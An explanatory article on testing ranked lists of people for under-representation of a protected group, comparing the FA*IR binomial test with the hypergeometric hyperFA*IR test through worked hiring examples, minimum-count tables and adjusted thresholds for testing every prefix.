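# Testing group representation in ranked lists: prefix-wise hypergeometric tests and the FA*IR method

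## What does it mean to test a ranked list for group representation?

A representation test for a ranked list checks whether members of a group, such as women or applicants from low-income families, appear near the top less often than chance would explain. FA*IR, published in 2017, is one such test. It counts the group's members in the first place, the first two places, the first three and so on down the list, and checks at each point whether the count is too low. If the list fails, FA*IR also reorders it. A later method, hyperFA*IR (2025), follows the same procedure but uses a different model of chance.

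Ranked lists of people are common. A university sorts its applicants by grades and admits from the top, and a job site shows recruiters profiles in order of supposed fit. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) write that automated matching of candidates to jobs is now "a load-bearing component of high-volume staffing pipelines". Six of the paper's seven authors work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup.

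A place near the top of a ranked list is worth more than one further down. *FA*IR* (Zehlike, Bonchi and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that most people who search a long list never reach the end, so a list can include plenty of women overall and still put them where few recruiters look. The cutoff is sharper in admissions, where an applicant ranked just below the last available place gets nothing, as Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups*.

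The *pool* is the n people who could appear in the list. The *protected group* is the group that the test checks for under-representation, and it has n_p members in the pool. A law or formal commitment usually defines this group, for example by disability, ethnicity or sex. The basic method classifies each candidate only as protected or not protected. A *prefix*, or top j, is the first j places of the list, and y_j is the number of protected candidates in it. The last position the test checks is k, which in practice is often the number of people an employer interviews or a website shows.

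The test also needs a *target proportion*, p, which is the share of protected candidates it compares each prefix with. Someone has to choose p, since it can't be derived statistically, and the choice can change the test's result. One natural choice is the protected group's share of the pool, n_p/n, so a pool with 40% women should yield lists with roughly 40% women from the top down. Other targets come from outside the pool. Zehlike and colleagues mention a US goal of 12% workers with disabilities in federal agencies, and a Spanish rule that women make up at least 40% of political candidates in larger voting districts.

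### Why an exact share will not do

A test can't require a ranked list to match the target share exactly at every position. The first place holds one person, so the protected share there is either 0% or 100% (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025, *hyperFA*IR*). A 50% target can't be met exactly in any prefix of odd length, and the shortest prefix that can meet a 30% target exactly is the top 10.

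Loosening the rule to "close to the target" helps only partly, because any fixed cut-off on the share treats short and long lists alike, while chance moves the share much more in short ones. Suppose half the pool belongs to the protected group and a fair coin decides each place. The protected share of the top 4 will then be 25% or less, meaning at most one protected candidate, in 5 lists out of 16. The share of the top 100 will be that low less than once in a million lists.

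Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, makes the same criticism of fairness audits in general. Auditors compare one number with a fixed threshold, such as the US four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate is suspect if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ferrara argues that this causes false alarms in small groups and missed disparities in large ones, and proposes hypothesis tests instead, which account for sample size. FA*IR had already used such tests for ranked lists.

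### Why one cut-off is not enough

Search results from XING, a job platform that recruiters use mostly in German-speaking countries, show what an employer would miss by testing only the top 10. Zehlike and colleagues collected the results in January 2017.

| Search | First ten places | Rarer gender in top 10 | Rarer gender in top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | F M M M M M M M M M | 10% (women) | 27% (women) |
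| Copywriter | M M M M M M F M M M | 10% (women) | 27% (women) |
| Market research analyst | F M F F F F F M F F | 20% (men) | 43% (men) |

The search for "economist" returned one woman among the first ten profiles and eleven among the first forty. A recruiter who stopped after one page would have formed a quite different idea of how many female economists there were from one who read on. The copywriter list has the same percentages of women at both points, so checking only the first 10 and the first 40 profiles would miss a difference between the two lists: the first five economists included a woman, while the first five copywriters were all men.

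These lists illustrate a problem but don't show how common it is, because the researchers ran 54 searches and kept three in which the top 10 and the top 40 clearly differed.

*Fairness in Ranking*, a survey by Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2021), makes the same point with an admissions example. Eight people apply, four of them women, and the top four by score are, in order, a man, a man, a woman and a man. Swapping the fourth applicant with the woman in fifth place puts two women in the top four, which satisfies a rule that applies only to the top four as a set. But if the admissions officer interviews in ranked order, the first two interviews still go to men. A rule that covers every prefix would also move a woman up to second place.

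### A fair list as a series of coin tosses

Deciding whether a count is too low to be due to chance requires a definition of chance. FA*IR uses the one in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs* (Yang and Stoyanovich, 2016). The survey, two of whose three authors also wrote that paper, credits it as the first to formalise fairness in a way that depends on rank.

The procedure starts from any existing ranking, such as one by score. It splits the list into two queues, one of protected candidates and one of everyone else, keeping the original order within each. It then fills a new list from the top, drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each place. If the number is below a fixed probability f, the place goes to the next person in the protected queue; otherwise it goes to the next person in the other queue. Once one queue is empty, the people left in the other fill the remaining places in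 order.

The coin, which is weighted unless f is 0.5, decides only which group gets the next place. Within each group, candidates are still ranked by score. Under this procedure, group membership has no effect on position beyond the odds that f sets.

Yang and Stoyanovich give three sample lists of five men and five women, with women as the protected group. At f = 0 all the men come first. At f = 0.3 the order is M M F M M F M F F F. At f = 0.5 men and women alternate perfectly, though the procedure's coin tosses would produce exactly that order only about once in 512 runs. Most runs would contain streaks, so a streak in a real list may be due to chance.

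The procedure had a humbler job at first. Its label in the 2016 paper is "Unfair ranking generator", and Yang and Stoyanovich used it to make artificial lists of known slant on which to try out three measures of fairness. The simplest, rND, compares the protected share in the top 10, top 20, top 30 and so on with the share in the whole pool:

rND = (1/Z) · Σ (1/log₂ i) · | y_i/i − n_p/n |, for i = 10, 20, 30, …

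The weight 1/log₂ i decreases down the list, so gaps near the top count more, and Z scales the result to between 0 (best) and 1 (worst). On lists of 1,000 people with 200, 500 or 800 protected members, rND was best when f was 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 respectively, which is when the coin's probability matched the protected group's share of the pool.

rND cannot distinguish bad luck from bias, because nobody can tell from a score of 0.15 alone whether a fair process would often do as badly. Zehlike and colleagues kept the generator but used it as the standard of comparison. A list fails if the coin-toss process, with f set to the target p, would rarely give so few protected candidates. FA*IR also tests only for too few protected candidates, whereas the absolute value in rND penalises too many as much as too few.

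### Null hypothesis, p-value, false rejection

This comparison is a hypothesis test. The *null hypothesis* is the claim that stands unless the data make it implausible. Here, it is that protected candidates had at least probability p of getting each place. The *null model* is the random process that represents a fair list, such as the coin tosses. The *p-value*, which is unrelated to the target p, is the probability that the null model produces a count at or below the observed one.

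The target for the copywriter list is 40% women. Under the null model, each place goes to a man with probability 0.6, so the probability of men filling the first five places is 0.6⁵, or about 0.078. This is the p-value for the top 5. The tester fixes a cut-off beforehand, called the *significance level* α, which Zehlike and colleagues set at 0.1. The list fails at the top 5 because 0.078 is below 0.1. It passes at the top 4, where the p-value is 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. The economist list's only woman is in first place, so the list passes through the top 8 but fails at the top 9, where the same target and cut-off require two women.

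If we choose a lower target of 30%, closer to the 27% of women among the forty profiles, the same two lists both pass at all ten positions. The copywriter list passes narrowly. Six men in a row have a p-value of 0.7⁶, about 0.12, and a seventh would have lowered it to 0.08.

A p-value of 0.13 means that 13% of lists from the null model would show a count this low or lower. It is often misread as a 13% probability that the list is fair. Fair processes sometimes produce unusual lists, so a test that rejects the most unusual ones will make some false rejections, or Type I errors. When α is 0.1, a single test rejects at most one fair list in ten. Testing ten prefixes gives a fair list ten chances to fail, so FA*IR applies a stricter adjusted threshold at each position. The XING verdicts are made without this adjustment, as in the illustration by Zehlike and colleagues.

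### From FA*IR to hyperFA*IR

The 2017 method handled one protected group, and its calculation of the adjusted threshold did not work for very short lists with a low target. *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo, 2020) corrected the calculation. In 2022 Zehlike and colleagues extended the test to several protected groups at once, replacing the coin tosses with rolls of a die that has one side for each group. In 2025 Cartier van Dissel and colleagues returned to two groups and changed the null model. Their method, hyperFA\*IR, replaces the binomial distribution, which describes independent tosses, with the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without putting anyone back. Each selection from a fixed pool leaves one person fewer to choose from, so the odds can change from one selection to the next. *New Approach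 Fixes Flaw in Fairness Algorithms*, an announcement from the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, where several of the researchers work, compares this to drawing cards from a deck.

### Twenty applicants

This invented example is small enough to test by hand under either model. An employer ranks 20 applicants, 10 protected (P) and 10 not (N), and will interview the first ten. So n = 20, n_p = 10 and k = 10, and the target proportion is the protected share of the pool, p = 0.5. The first ten places, in order, are N N N N P N N P N P.

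| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | N | N | N | N | P | N | N | P | N | P |
| Protected so far, y_j | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Average under the target | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |

Three of the ten protected applicants are in the top half of the list and get an interview, while the other seven are in the bottom half with three non-protected applicants. Three looks low against the average of five expected by chance, but it is harder to say where the list looks worst. It is two protected applicants short of the average at both position 4 and position 10. These shortfalls are not equivalent, because the list has none of the expected two at position 4 and three of the expected five at position 10. The largest gap by headcount is 2.5 people, at positions 7 and 9. Whether any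 of these gaps is too large to be luck depends on the p-value at each position, which differs between the coin-flip (binomial) and card-draw (hypergeometric) models.

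## How is the count at one position tested, with and without a finite pool?

For the employer's list of 20 applicants, the choice between the binomial and hypergeometric models can change the result. If three of the top 10 applicants are protected, the p-value is 0.172 under the binomial model and 0.089 under the hypergeometric model. With a cut-off of 0.1, the top 10 passes the binomial test but fails the hypergeometric one.

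### The binomial test

Under the binomial model, each place goes to a protected candidate with probability p, whoever is ranked above. The probability of exactly y protected candidates in the top j is

P(Y_j = y) = C(j, y) · p^y · (1 − p)^(j−y).

Y_j is the random count under the model, while y_j is the count in the real list. C(j, y), read "j choose y", is the number of ways to pick which y of the j places hold protected candidates. It equals j!/(y!(j−y)!), where j! means 1 × 2 × … × j. The product of the other two factors is the probability of each such arrangement.

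The p-value adds up these probabilities from zero to y_j:

F_j(y_j) = P(Y_j = 0) + P(Y_j = 1) + … + P(Y_j = y_j).

F_j is the *cumulative* probability. The prefix fails if F_j(y_j) is at or below the threshold. The test is one-sided, so a prefix can't fail for having too many protected candidates.

The employer's list has no protected applicant in the top 4. With p = 0.5, the probability of this is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. For the top 10, there are 1,024 equally likely sequences of protected and unprotected applicants. One has no protected applicant, 10 have one, 45 have two and 120 have three, so the probability of three or fewer is 176/1,024, or 0.172.

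### The hypergeometric test

Under the hypergeometric model, a fair list is a random shuffle of the applicants. If n_p of the n applicants are protected, and protected candidates hold y_j of the first j places, the probability that the next place goes to a protected candidate is (n_p − y_j)/(n − j). The employer's pool starts with 10 protected applicants out of 20. If non-protected applicants take the first four places, 10 of the remaining 16 applicants are protected, so the probability for fifth place is 0.625. Under the binomial model it is still 0.5.

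Drawing without replacement changes the probabilities more when the pool is small. Minitab's *What is the hypergeometric distribution?*, a help page for statistics software, gives an example with blood types. If 53,000 of 100,000 people have type O+ blood, picking one of them lowers the probability that the next person has it from 0.530000 to 0.529995. If 7 of 10 people have it, the probability falls from 0.7 to 0.667.

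The probability of exactly y protected candidates in the top j is now

P(Y_j = y) = C(n_p, y) · C(n − n_p, j − y) / C(n, j).

The denominator is the number of ways to choose j people from the whole pool. The numerator counts the choices that contain exactly y of the n_p protected candidates and j − y of the n − n_p others. The p-value is again the sum from zero to y_j, and the rejection rule is the same.

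For the top 4, multiplying the probabilities place by place gives 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 × 7/17 = 0.043. The first factor is one half, as in the binomial calculation, and the other three are smaller. For the top 10, there are 184,756 ways to choose which ten applicants get an interview. Of these, 14,400 include exactly three protected applicants, 2,025 include two, 100 include one and 1 includes none. The probability of three or fewer is therefore 16,526/184,756 = 0.089.

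The one-sided Fisher's exact test, which compares two groups' success rates, uses the same calculation. Here the employer interviews 3 of the 10 protected applicants and 7 of the 10 others.

### Why a finite pool makes the test stricter

Both models produce five protected applicants in the top 10 on average, but the hypergeometric counts stay closer to five. The usual measure of spread is the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. For the binomial count it is j · p · (1 − p), which is 2.5 for the top 10. For the hypergeometric count it is

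j · p · (1 − p) · (n − j)/(n − 1), with p = n_p/n.

The last factor is 10/19 here, which reduces the variance to 1.3. TU Berlin's *The Hypergeometric Distribution*, a teaching page, calls this factor the finite population correction and explains that "each draw constrains the next". A run of non-protected applicants leaves a larger protected share in the pool, so the next place is more likely to go to a protected applicant. Because low counts tend to be offset in this way, a count that stays low is stronger evidence against a fair shuffle.

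The correction is 1 at j = 1, where the two models agree, and 0 at j = n, where the prefix contains the whole pool. The count at j = n is always n_p, so testing it gives the employer no information.

A smaller variance doesn't by itself prove that every low count becomes less likely. The statistician Werner Uhlmann proved the result that the test needs in 1966. If B_j is the binomial count and H_j the hypergeometric one, then

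P(H_j ≤ y) ≤ P(B_j ≤ y) whenever y ≤ pj − 1.

The hypergeometric p-value is never larger than the binomial one if the count is at least one below its average. *An exposition of the Uhlmann (1966) inequality* (Dudley, 2007) gives the proof, along with the mirror-image result for counts at least one above the average. It also shows that the hypergeometric p-value rises towards the binomial one as the pool grows, if the protected share stays the same.

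The inequality can fail when the count is closer to its average. If 4 of 10 candidates are protected, the top 3 contains 1.2 of them on average. The probability that it contains one or none is 0.667 under the hypergeometric model and 0.648 under the binomial. Neither p-value is near a usual cut-off, so the exception doesn't change the test result in this example.

Cartier van Dissel and colleagues misstate Uhlmann's inequality by applying it to the probability of each single count. Under their version, a count below the average would be less likely under the hypergeometric model than under the binomial. The employer's pool is a counterexample. The average number of protected applicants in the top 10 is five, but the probability of exactly four is 0.239 under the hypergeometric model and 0.205 under the binomial. The mistake doesn't affect their test, which uses cumulative probabilities. The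 probability of four or fewer is 0.328 under the hypergeometric model and 0.377 under the binomial, which is the order Uhlmann's theorem requires.

It follows that any prefix whose protected count is at least one below its average, and which fails the binomial test, also fails the hypergeometric test at the same threshold. The reverse isn't true, and the binomial test can be much more lenient than its user intended. At a threshold of 0.1, the employer's top 10 fails the binomial test only if it includes two or fewer protected applicants. A random shuffle of these 20 people produces such a list 1.2% of the time, although the employer was willing to reject 10% of fair lists. A top 10 with three protected applicants also fails the hypergeometric test, which therefore rejects 8.9% of shuffles. Rejecting lists with four as well would raise this to 33%, so no limit on the count can get closer to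 10% without exceeding it.

### The minimum-count tables

For every position j, the tester can calculate in advance the smallest count that passes, m(j), which is the smallest y for which F_j(y) is above the threshold. Checking a new list then only requires comparing its counts with these minimums, without calculating any p-values.

At position 6, with a threshold of 0.1, the binomial model gives a probability of 0.016 for no protected applicants in the top 6 and 0.109 for one or none. The second figure is above the threshold, so one protected applicant is enough. Under the hypergeometric model, the probability of one or none is 0.070, which is below the threshold, and the probability of two or fewer is 0.314, so the minimum is two.

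Repeating this for the first ten positions gives both tables. They appear below with the p-values for the employer's list.

| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected so far, y_j | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Binomial p-value | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.188 | 0.109 | 0.063 | 0.145 | 0.090 | 0.172 |
| Hypergeometric p-value | 0.500 | 0.237 | 0.105 | 0.043 | 0.152 | 0.070 | 0.029 | 0.085 | 0.035 | 0.089 |
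| Binomial minimum, m(j) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Hypergeometric minimum, m(j) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The hypergeometric minimum is one higher than the binomial minimum at positions 6, 8 and 10, and the same at the other positions. No list can fail the test at the first three positions under either model, because even a top 3 with no protected applicants has a p-value above 0.1.

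The employer's list falls short of the binomial minimum at positions 4, 7 and 9, and of the hypergeometric minimum at position 4 and at every position from 6 to 10. Positions 4 and 7 tie for the lowest binomial p-value, at exactly 0.0625, but position 7 clearly has the lowest hypergeometric p-value. Under the hypergeometric model, one protected applicant in the first seven is less likely than none in the first four, because the first seven positions use up six of the ten non-protected applicants.

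These minimums are right for an employer who decided in advance to test one particular position. Testing all ten positions requires a stricter threshold, which lowers the minimum at some of them.

The binomial table depends only on p and the threshold, so Zehlike and colleagues could print one set of rows for lists of any kind. Their row for p = 0.5 begins with the ten binomial minimums above. A hypergeometric table also depends on n and n_p, so the tester needs a new one for each pool.

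### When one group runs out

A finite pool can run out of candidates from one group, so Yang and Stoyanovich fill the last places from whichever group is left. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues call this version of the coin-toss process the finite binomial model, to distinguish it from the standard binomial distribution.

The binomial calculation matches the coin-toss process up to place j if each group has at least j members, because neither group can run out before then. Zehlike and colleagues assume that there are at least k candidates of each kind and that the pool is much larger than k. With ten of each kind and k = 10, the employer's pool just meets the first assumption but doesn't meet the second. The binomial calculation for the top 10 is therefore correct for the coin-toss process, but that process is a poor description of a random draw from 20 people.

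Coin tosses cause problems further down the list. When they are used to rank the employer's 20 applicants, the first four places all go to the same group 12.5% of the time, and the last four do so 45% of the time. Small imbalances build up during the tosses, so the applicants left for the last places are often all from one group. In a random shuffle, the figure is 8.7% at both ends.

A test that defines fairness by coin-toss lists will therefore accept very lopsided endings. Suppose the last five of the 20 applicants are all protected. The top 15 then contains five protected applicants, the fewest possible for this pool. Yet the binomial p-value is 0.151, so the list passes at position 15 with a threshold of 0.1. No ordering of these applicants can fail the binomial test at that threshold from position 15 onwards. The hypergeometric p-value for the same top 15 is 0.016.

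The textbook formula is also harder to interpret here, because 0.059 of the 0.151 comes from counts of zero to four, which this pool can't produce. The coin-toss process turns all of those cases into a count of five, so the total stays the same.

### A test of the top is also a test of the rest

If W protected candidates are in the n − k places below the top k, then Y_k + W = n_p. If three protected applicants are in the employer's top 10, the other seven are in the bottom 10.

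A shuffled list is just as likely to come out in reverse order, so the bottom n − k places are also a random draw from the pool. The hypergeometric probability of three or fewer protected applicants in the top 10 is 0.089, the same as the probability of seven or more in the bottom 10. A one-sided test for too few protected applicants at the top is therefore the same as a one-sided test for too many at the bottom.

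A two-sided test checks for both too few and too many protected candidates, usually with half of α for each. With α = 0.1, a prefix fails if its count is so low, or so high, that a shuffle would produce one at least that extreme no more than 5% of the time. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues prove that the top k passes this test exactly when the remaining n − k places pass it. In the employer's pool, the top 10 and the remaining places both pass if the top 10 contains between three and seven protected applicants. The employer's list fails the one-sided test at position 10 but passes the two-sided test there, because its p-value of 0.089 is below 0.1 but above 0.05.

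The binomial model doesn't have this property. If none of the top 4 applicants are protected, all ten protected applicants are in the bottom 16. Treating the top 4 as coin tosses gives a p-value of 0.0625 for too few protected applicants, while treating the bottom 16 as coin tosses gives 0.227 for too many. At a cut-off of 0.1, the same list fails the first test and passes the second. The hypergeometric p-value is 0.043 in both cases.

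However, the equivalence covers only the number of protected candidates in the remaining places, not their order. Those candidates could all still be at the bottom, which only tests at later positions would detect.

### Which model fits which list

The share of the pool that the prefix takes up, k/n, matters most. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues use the common rule of thumb that the binomial and hypergeometric distributions diverge once k/n is above about 10%. Treibergs (2011), in *Approximating the Hypergeometric by Binomial Distribution Example*, a handout for a university mathematics course, quotes a stricter rule from Devore that allows the binomial only up to 5%.

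Neither figure marks an abrupt change. In the table below, only the size of the pool varies. The employer's top 10 always has exactly three protected candidates, and half the pool is always protected.

| Pool size n | Top 10 as a share of the pool | p-value for three or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0.089 |
| 40 | 25% | 0.137 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.159 |
| 200 | 5% | 0.166 |
| Unlimited (binomial) | close to 0% | 0.172 |

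At 10%, the p-values differ by 0.013. In a pool of 100, the hypergeometric and binomial minimum counts at a threshold of 0.1 are the same at each of the first ten positions, so the choice of model can't change a result there.

Dümbgen, Samworth and Wellner (2019), in *Bounding distributional errors via density ratios*, prove that the two models' probabilities for any event differ by at most (j − 1)/n, as long as j − 1 is no more than half of n. For the top 10 of 100 people, the limit is 0.09. This supports the rule of thumb, but on its own it isn't very reassuring for a test with a cut-off of 0.1, since an error of 0.09 could turn a clear failure into a pass. The differences in the table are much smaller than the limit.

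The 10% rule is less safe when the threshold is very strict, because a small absolute difference between very small p-values can be a large relative one. For example, the probability of no protected candidates in the top 10 of the pool of 100 is 0.00098 under the binomial model and 0.00059 under the hypergeometric, which is 39% lower.

Shortlists often include well over 10% of the pool. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues give the example of a company that shortlists 30 of 50 applicants. The finite population correction is then 20/49, so the variance is less than half the binomial variance, which makes the hypergeometric model the obvious choice.

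They also recommend the hypergeometric test when the protected group is small, but group size seems to matter much less unless the prefix covers a good part of the pool. The finite population correction contains n and j but not n_p. Their example is a scholarship programme with 100 applicants, 5 of them protected, and 15 awards. If no protected applicant receives an award, the p-value is 0.44 under the hypergeometric model and 0.46 under the binomial, so the list easily passes both tests. With 40 awards and still no protected recipient, the p-values would be 0.073 and 0.129, so at a cut-off of 0.1 the list would fail the hypergeometric test but pass the binomial one.

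When the protected group is small, the two tests differ most at the bottom of the list. Suppose a pool of ten has one protected candidate, who is ranked last. A random shuffle puts that person last 10% of the time, so the top 9 just fails the hypergeometric test at 0.1. The coin-toss process leaves the top 9 without a protected candidate 39% of the time, so the list passes that test. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues recommend the hypergeometric model whenever low positions have consequences, as on a waiting list for housing.

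The binomial model is the practical choice when n is very large or unknown, since a hypergeometric test requires both n and n_p. One example is the first ten results of a web search, where the number of indexed pages is enormous and irrelevant to the question. Similarly, the pool in rolling recruitment has no fixed size because applications keep arriving after the first interviews.

The target proportion can also determine whether to use the binomial or the hypergeometric model. When the pool is shuffled at random, the top positions match the pool's own protected share on average, so the hypergeometric test described here can only use p = n_p/n. An employer with an outside target, such as 40% women when 25% of applicants are women, can set p to 0.4 in the binomial model, but would need weighted draws to use that target in the hypergeometric model.

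Lawyers have argued about the same choice in cases that don't involve ranking. According to Ikuta (2008), in *Why Binomial Distributions Do Not Work as Proof of Employment Discrimination*, most US courts that use statistics to decide whether an employer's hiring pattern could be due to chance rely on approximations based on the binomial distribution. Ikuta argues this is a mistake because the model assumes independent trials, which hiring decisions don't justify.

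## Why does testing every position need a stricter threshold, and how is it found?

An employer who tests all ten positions at a threshold of 0.1 will reject 12.9% of fair lists under the binomial model and 15.5% under the hypergeometric model. These rates exceed 10% because a fair list that passes at one position can fail at another. FA\*IR and hyperFA\*IR therefore test every prefix at a stricter *adjusted threshold*, α_c, chosen to bring the overall rate of false rejections back to α. FA\*IR calculates α_c and hyperFA\*IR estimates it by simulation. Geneticists have had an exact method for the hypergeometric version since 2007.

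### How false rejections add up

The binomial rate is easy to check by hand. At a threshold of 0.1, the minimum-count table for the first ten positions is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. The number of protected applicants never falls down a list, so a list that has passed every earlier test can fail only where the minimum rises, at positions 4, 7 and 9.

Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences, 64 begin with four non-protected applicants and fail at position 4. Another 32 have one protected applicant in the first four places and none in the next three, so they fail at position 7. A further 36 fail at position 9 because they have only two protected applicants by then. In total, 132 of the 1,024 sequences fail, or 12.9%.

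Under the hypergeometric model, the minimum number of protected applicants rises at positions 4, 6, 8 and 10. A random shuffle can arrange the 10 protected and 10 non-protected applicants in 184,756 equally likely ways. The test at position 4 rejects 8,008 of these, and the tests at positions 6, 8 and 10 reject a further 8,008, 6,930 and 5,760. Together, the tests reject 28,706 arrangements, or 15.5%.

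The probability of at least one false rejection, called the *family-wise error rate*, grows as the list gets longer, so longer lists need stricter thresholds. In Cartier van Dissel and colleagues' example of 100 candidates, 30 of them protected, testing the whole list at α = 0.1 requires a threshold of 0.0159 at each position.

Testing only the position that looks worst still requires a stricter threshold, because finding that position means looking at all the others first. *The XL-mHG Test For Enrichment* (Wagner, 2015) gives an example that tests whether 5 marked items in a list of 20 are concentrated near the top. The p-value is 0.032 for the top 4, 0.073 for the top 5 and 0.014 for the top 6. At a significance threshold of 0.05, an analyst who chose the top 5 in advance would find no significant result, while one who chose the top 6 after seeing the list would report a significant one.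 After allowing for every possible choice of position, Wagner gets a p-value of 0.024.

### Why Šidák's correction is too strict

For k independent tests, a standard formula called Šidák's correction gives the right threshold:

α_c = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k).

A fair list passes one test with probability 1 − α_c, so it passes all k tests with probability (1 − α_c)^k. The formula sets this equal to 1 − α. For ten tests and α = 0.1, the threshold α_c is 0.0105.

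Prefixes of the same list are far from independent, though. The top 5 consists of the top 4 and one more person, so a list with too few protected applicants at position 4 often has too few at position 5 as well. A list wrongly rejected by both tests counts as only one false rejection.

In the employer's binomial table, the test at position 9 alone rejects 9.0% of fair lists, the tests at positions 4 and 7 reject 6.3% each, and the tests at four other positions reject smaller shares. If the ten tests were independent, together they would reject 30% of fair lists, more than twice the actual 12.9%.

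Šidák's threshold therefore makes the test much too lenient towards unfair lists. At 0.0105, the binomial test requires only one protected applicant in the top 7 and rejects 0.8% of fair lists, while the hypergeometric test rejects 1.3%. The employer was willing to reject 10% of fair lists, so both tests would miss many unfair lists that a better-calibrated test would catch. The employer's list passes both tests.

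### How FA\*IR calculates the threshold

Zehlike and colleagues start with a trial threshold, calculate how often it would reject a fair list, and adjust the threshold until that rate is α. The rate is hard to calculate because a long list can pass in an enormous number of ways.

They solve this by dividing the list into blocks, each ending where the minimum rises. In the employer's unadjusted table, the first block is positions 1 to 4, the second is 5 to 7 and the third is 8 and 9. A list can't start to fail partway through a block, so the calculation only has to check the count at the end of each one.

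After the first block, the probabilities of zero to four protected applicants are 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. Lists with none have failed, so the calculation sets the first probability to zero. It then combines the others with the possible results of the three coin tosses in the second block, and removes lists that still have fewer than two protected applicants. It treats the third block the same way, with a minimum of three. The remaining probabilities add up to 892/1,024, which is the probability of passing. Position 10 can be ignored because it has the same minimum as position 9.

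The calculation takes roughly k² steps for each trial threshold. The result depends on k, p and α but not on the candidates, so a job site that always shows 100 profiles with the same target needs to run it only once.

Zehlike and colleagues published thresholds for α = 0.1. Those for p = 0.5 appear below next to Šidák's.

| Positions tested, k | FA\*IR threshold | Šidák threshold |
|---|---|---|
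| 40 | 0.0313 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0207 | 0.0011 |
| 1,000 | 0.0096 | 0.0001 |
| 1,500 | 0.0084 | 0.00007 |

Lengthening the list from 100 to 1,000 positions cuts Šidák's threshold to a tenth, but FA\*IR's only to about half. Prefixes overlap more in longer lists, and at 1,000 positions FA\*IR's threshold is about 90 times Šidák's. The target proportion p has a smaller effect. At k = 1,000, FA\*IR's threshold ranges from 0.0093 for p = 0.6 to 0.0140 for p = 0.1.

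To check the calculation, Zehlike and colleagues generated fair lists with the coin-toss process and counted how many failed the test. The rejection rates, averaged over 10,000 runs for each setting, closely matched the calculated ones, including for lists of 1,000 and 1,500 places.

### Why short lists have no exact threshold

Zehlike and colleagues found no suitable threshold at k = 40 for targets of 0.4 or less, or at k = 100 for targets of 0.2 or less.

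The threshold affects the test only through the minimum-count table, and many thresholds produce the same table. In the employer's ten-position example, as the threshold falls from 0.1, the table stays the same until the threshold passes one of the possible prefix p-values. The table then changes, and the rejection rate drops suddenly.

| Binomial threshold | Minimum counts, positions 1 to 10 | Fair lists rejected |
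|---|---|---|
| 0.0898 to 0.1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 12.9% |
| 0.0625 to just under 0.0898 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 11.1% |
| 0.0547 to just under 0.0625 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 7.5% |

No threshold gives 10%, or any other value between 7.5% and 11.1%, so a search for one that gives exactly 10% would keep halving the interval around 0.0625 without finding one.

In their 2020 correction, Zehlike and colleagues search through tables instead of thresholds. They define a table's *mass* as the sum of its entries. Lowering the threshold never raises an entry, so different tables for the same k and p have different masses. The tables can therefore be ordered by mass, and there are at most about k²/2 of them. The search repeatedly halves the range of thresholds, comparing the masses at its two ends, until it finds the tables whose rejection rates are on either side of α.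 It then picks the one whose rate is closest to α.

The nearest rate may be above α. For the employer, 11.1% is nearer to 10% than 7.5% is, so the rule selects the 11.1% table. An employer who has promised to reject no more than 10% of fair lists would then break that promise slightly. The choice of table also changes the result for the employer's list. The list fails the 11.1% table because it has no protected applicant in the top 4, but it passes the 7.5% table, with counts equal to the minimum at every position.

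An implementation of the 2020 search should also include an extra stopping rule. The printed version stops when the tables on either side of α differ in mass by one, or by two with another table in between. Neither condition is met for the employer, whose two tables have masses of 12 and 10. No table has a mass of 11 because the minimums at positions 4 and 7 both change at exactly 0.0625.

### How hyperFA\*IR simulates the threshold

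FA\*IR's block calculation relies on coin tosses being independent, so the first block's outcome doesn't affect the second. Draws from a finite pool are dependent, which is why Cartier van Dissel and colleagues call an exact calculation for the hypergeometric model "infeasible" and use simulation instead.

Their method reduces each list to one number, its smallest prefix p-value:

Z_k = the smallest of F_1(Y_1), F_2(Y_2), …, F_k(Y_k).

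A list fails at least one test at a given threshold exactly when Z_k is at or below that threshold. Knowing how often fair lists produce each value of Z_k is therefore enough to find α_c.

The program shuffles the pool, calculates the p-value at each of the first k positions and records the smallest. After many shuffles, it sorts the recorded values from lowest to highest. With α = 0.1, the adjusted threshold is the value one tenth of the way through the sorted list. The program can reuse the same shuffles for other values of k by taking the smallest p-value over a different number of positions.

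The accuracy depends on the number of shuffles, N. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a simulated distribution is likely to be from the true one at any point. To be within ε everywhere with 90% confidence, they need

N = ln(20)/(2ε²).

For an error of 0.001, this is about 1.5 million lists. Because ε is squared, an error of 0.0001 would take 150 million.

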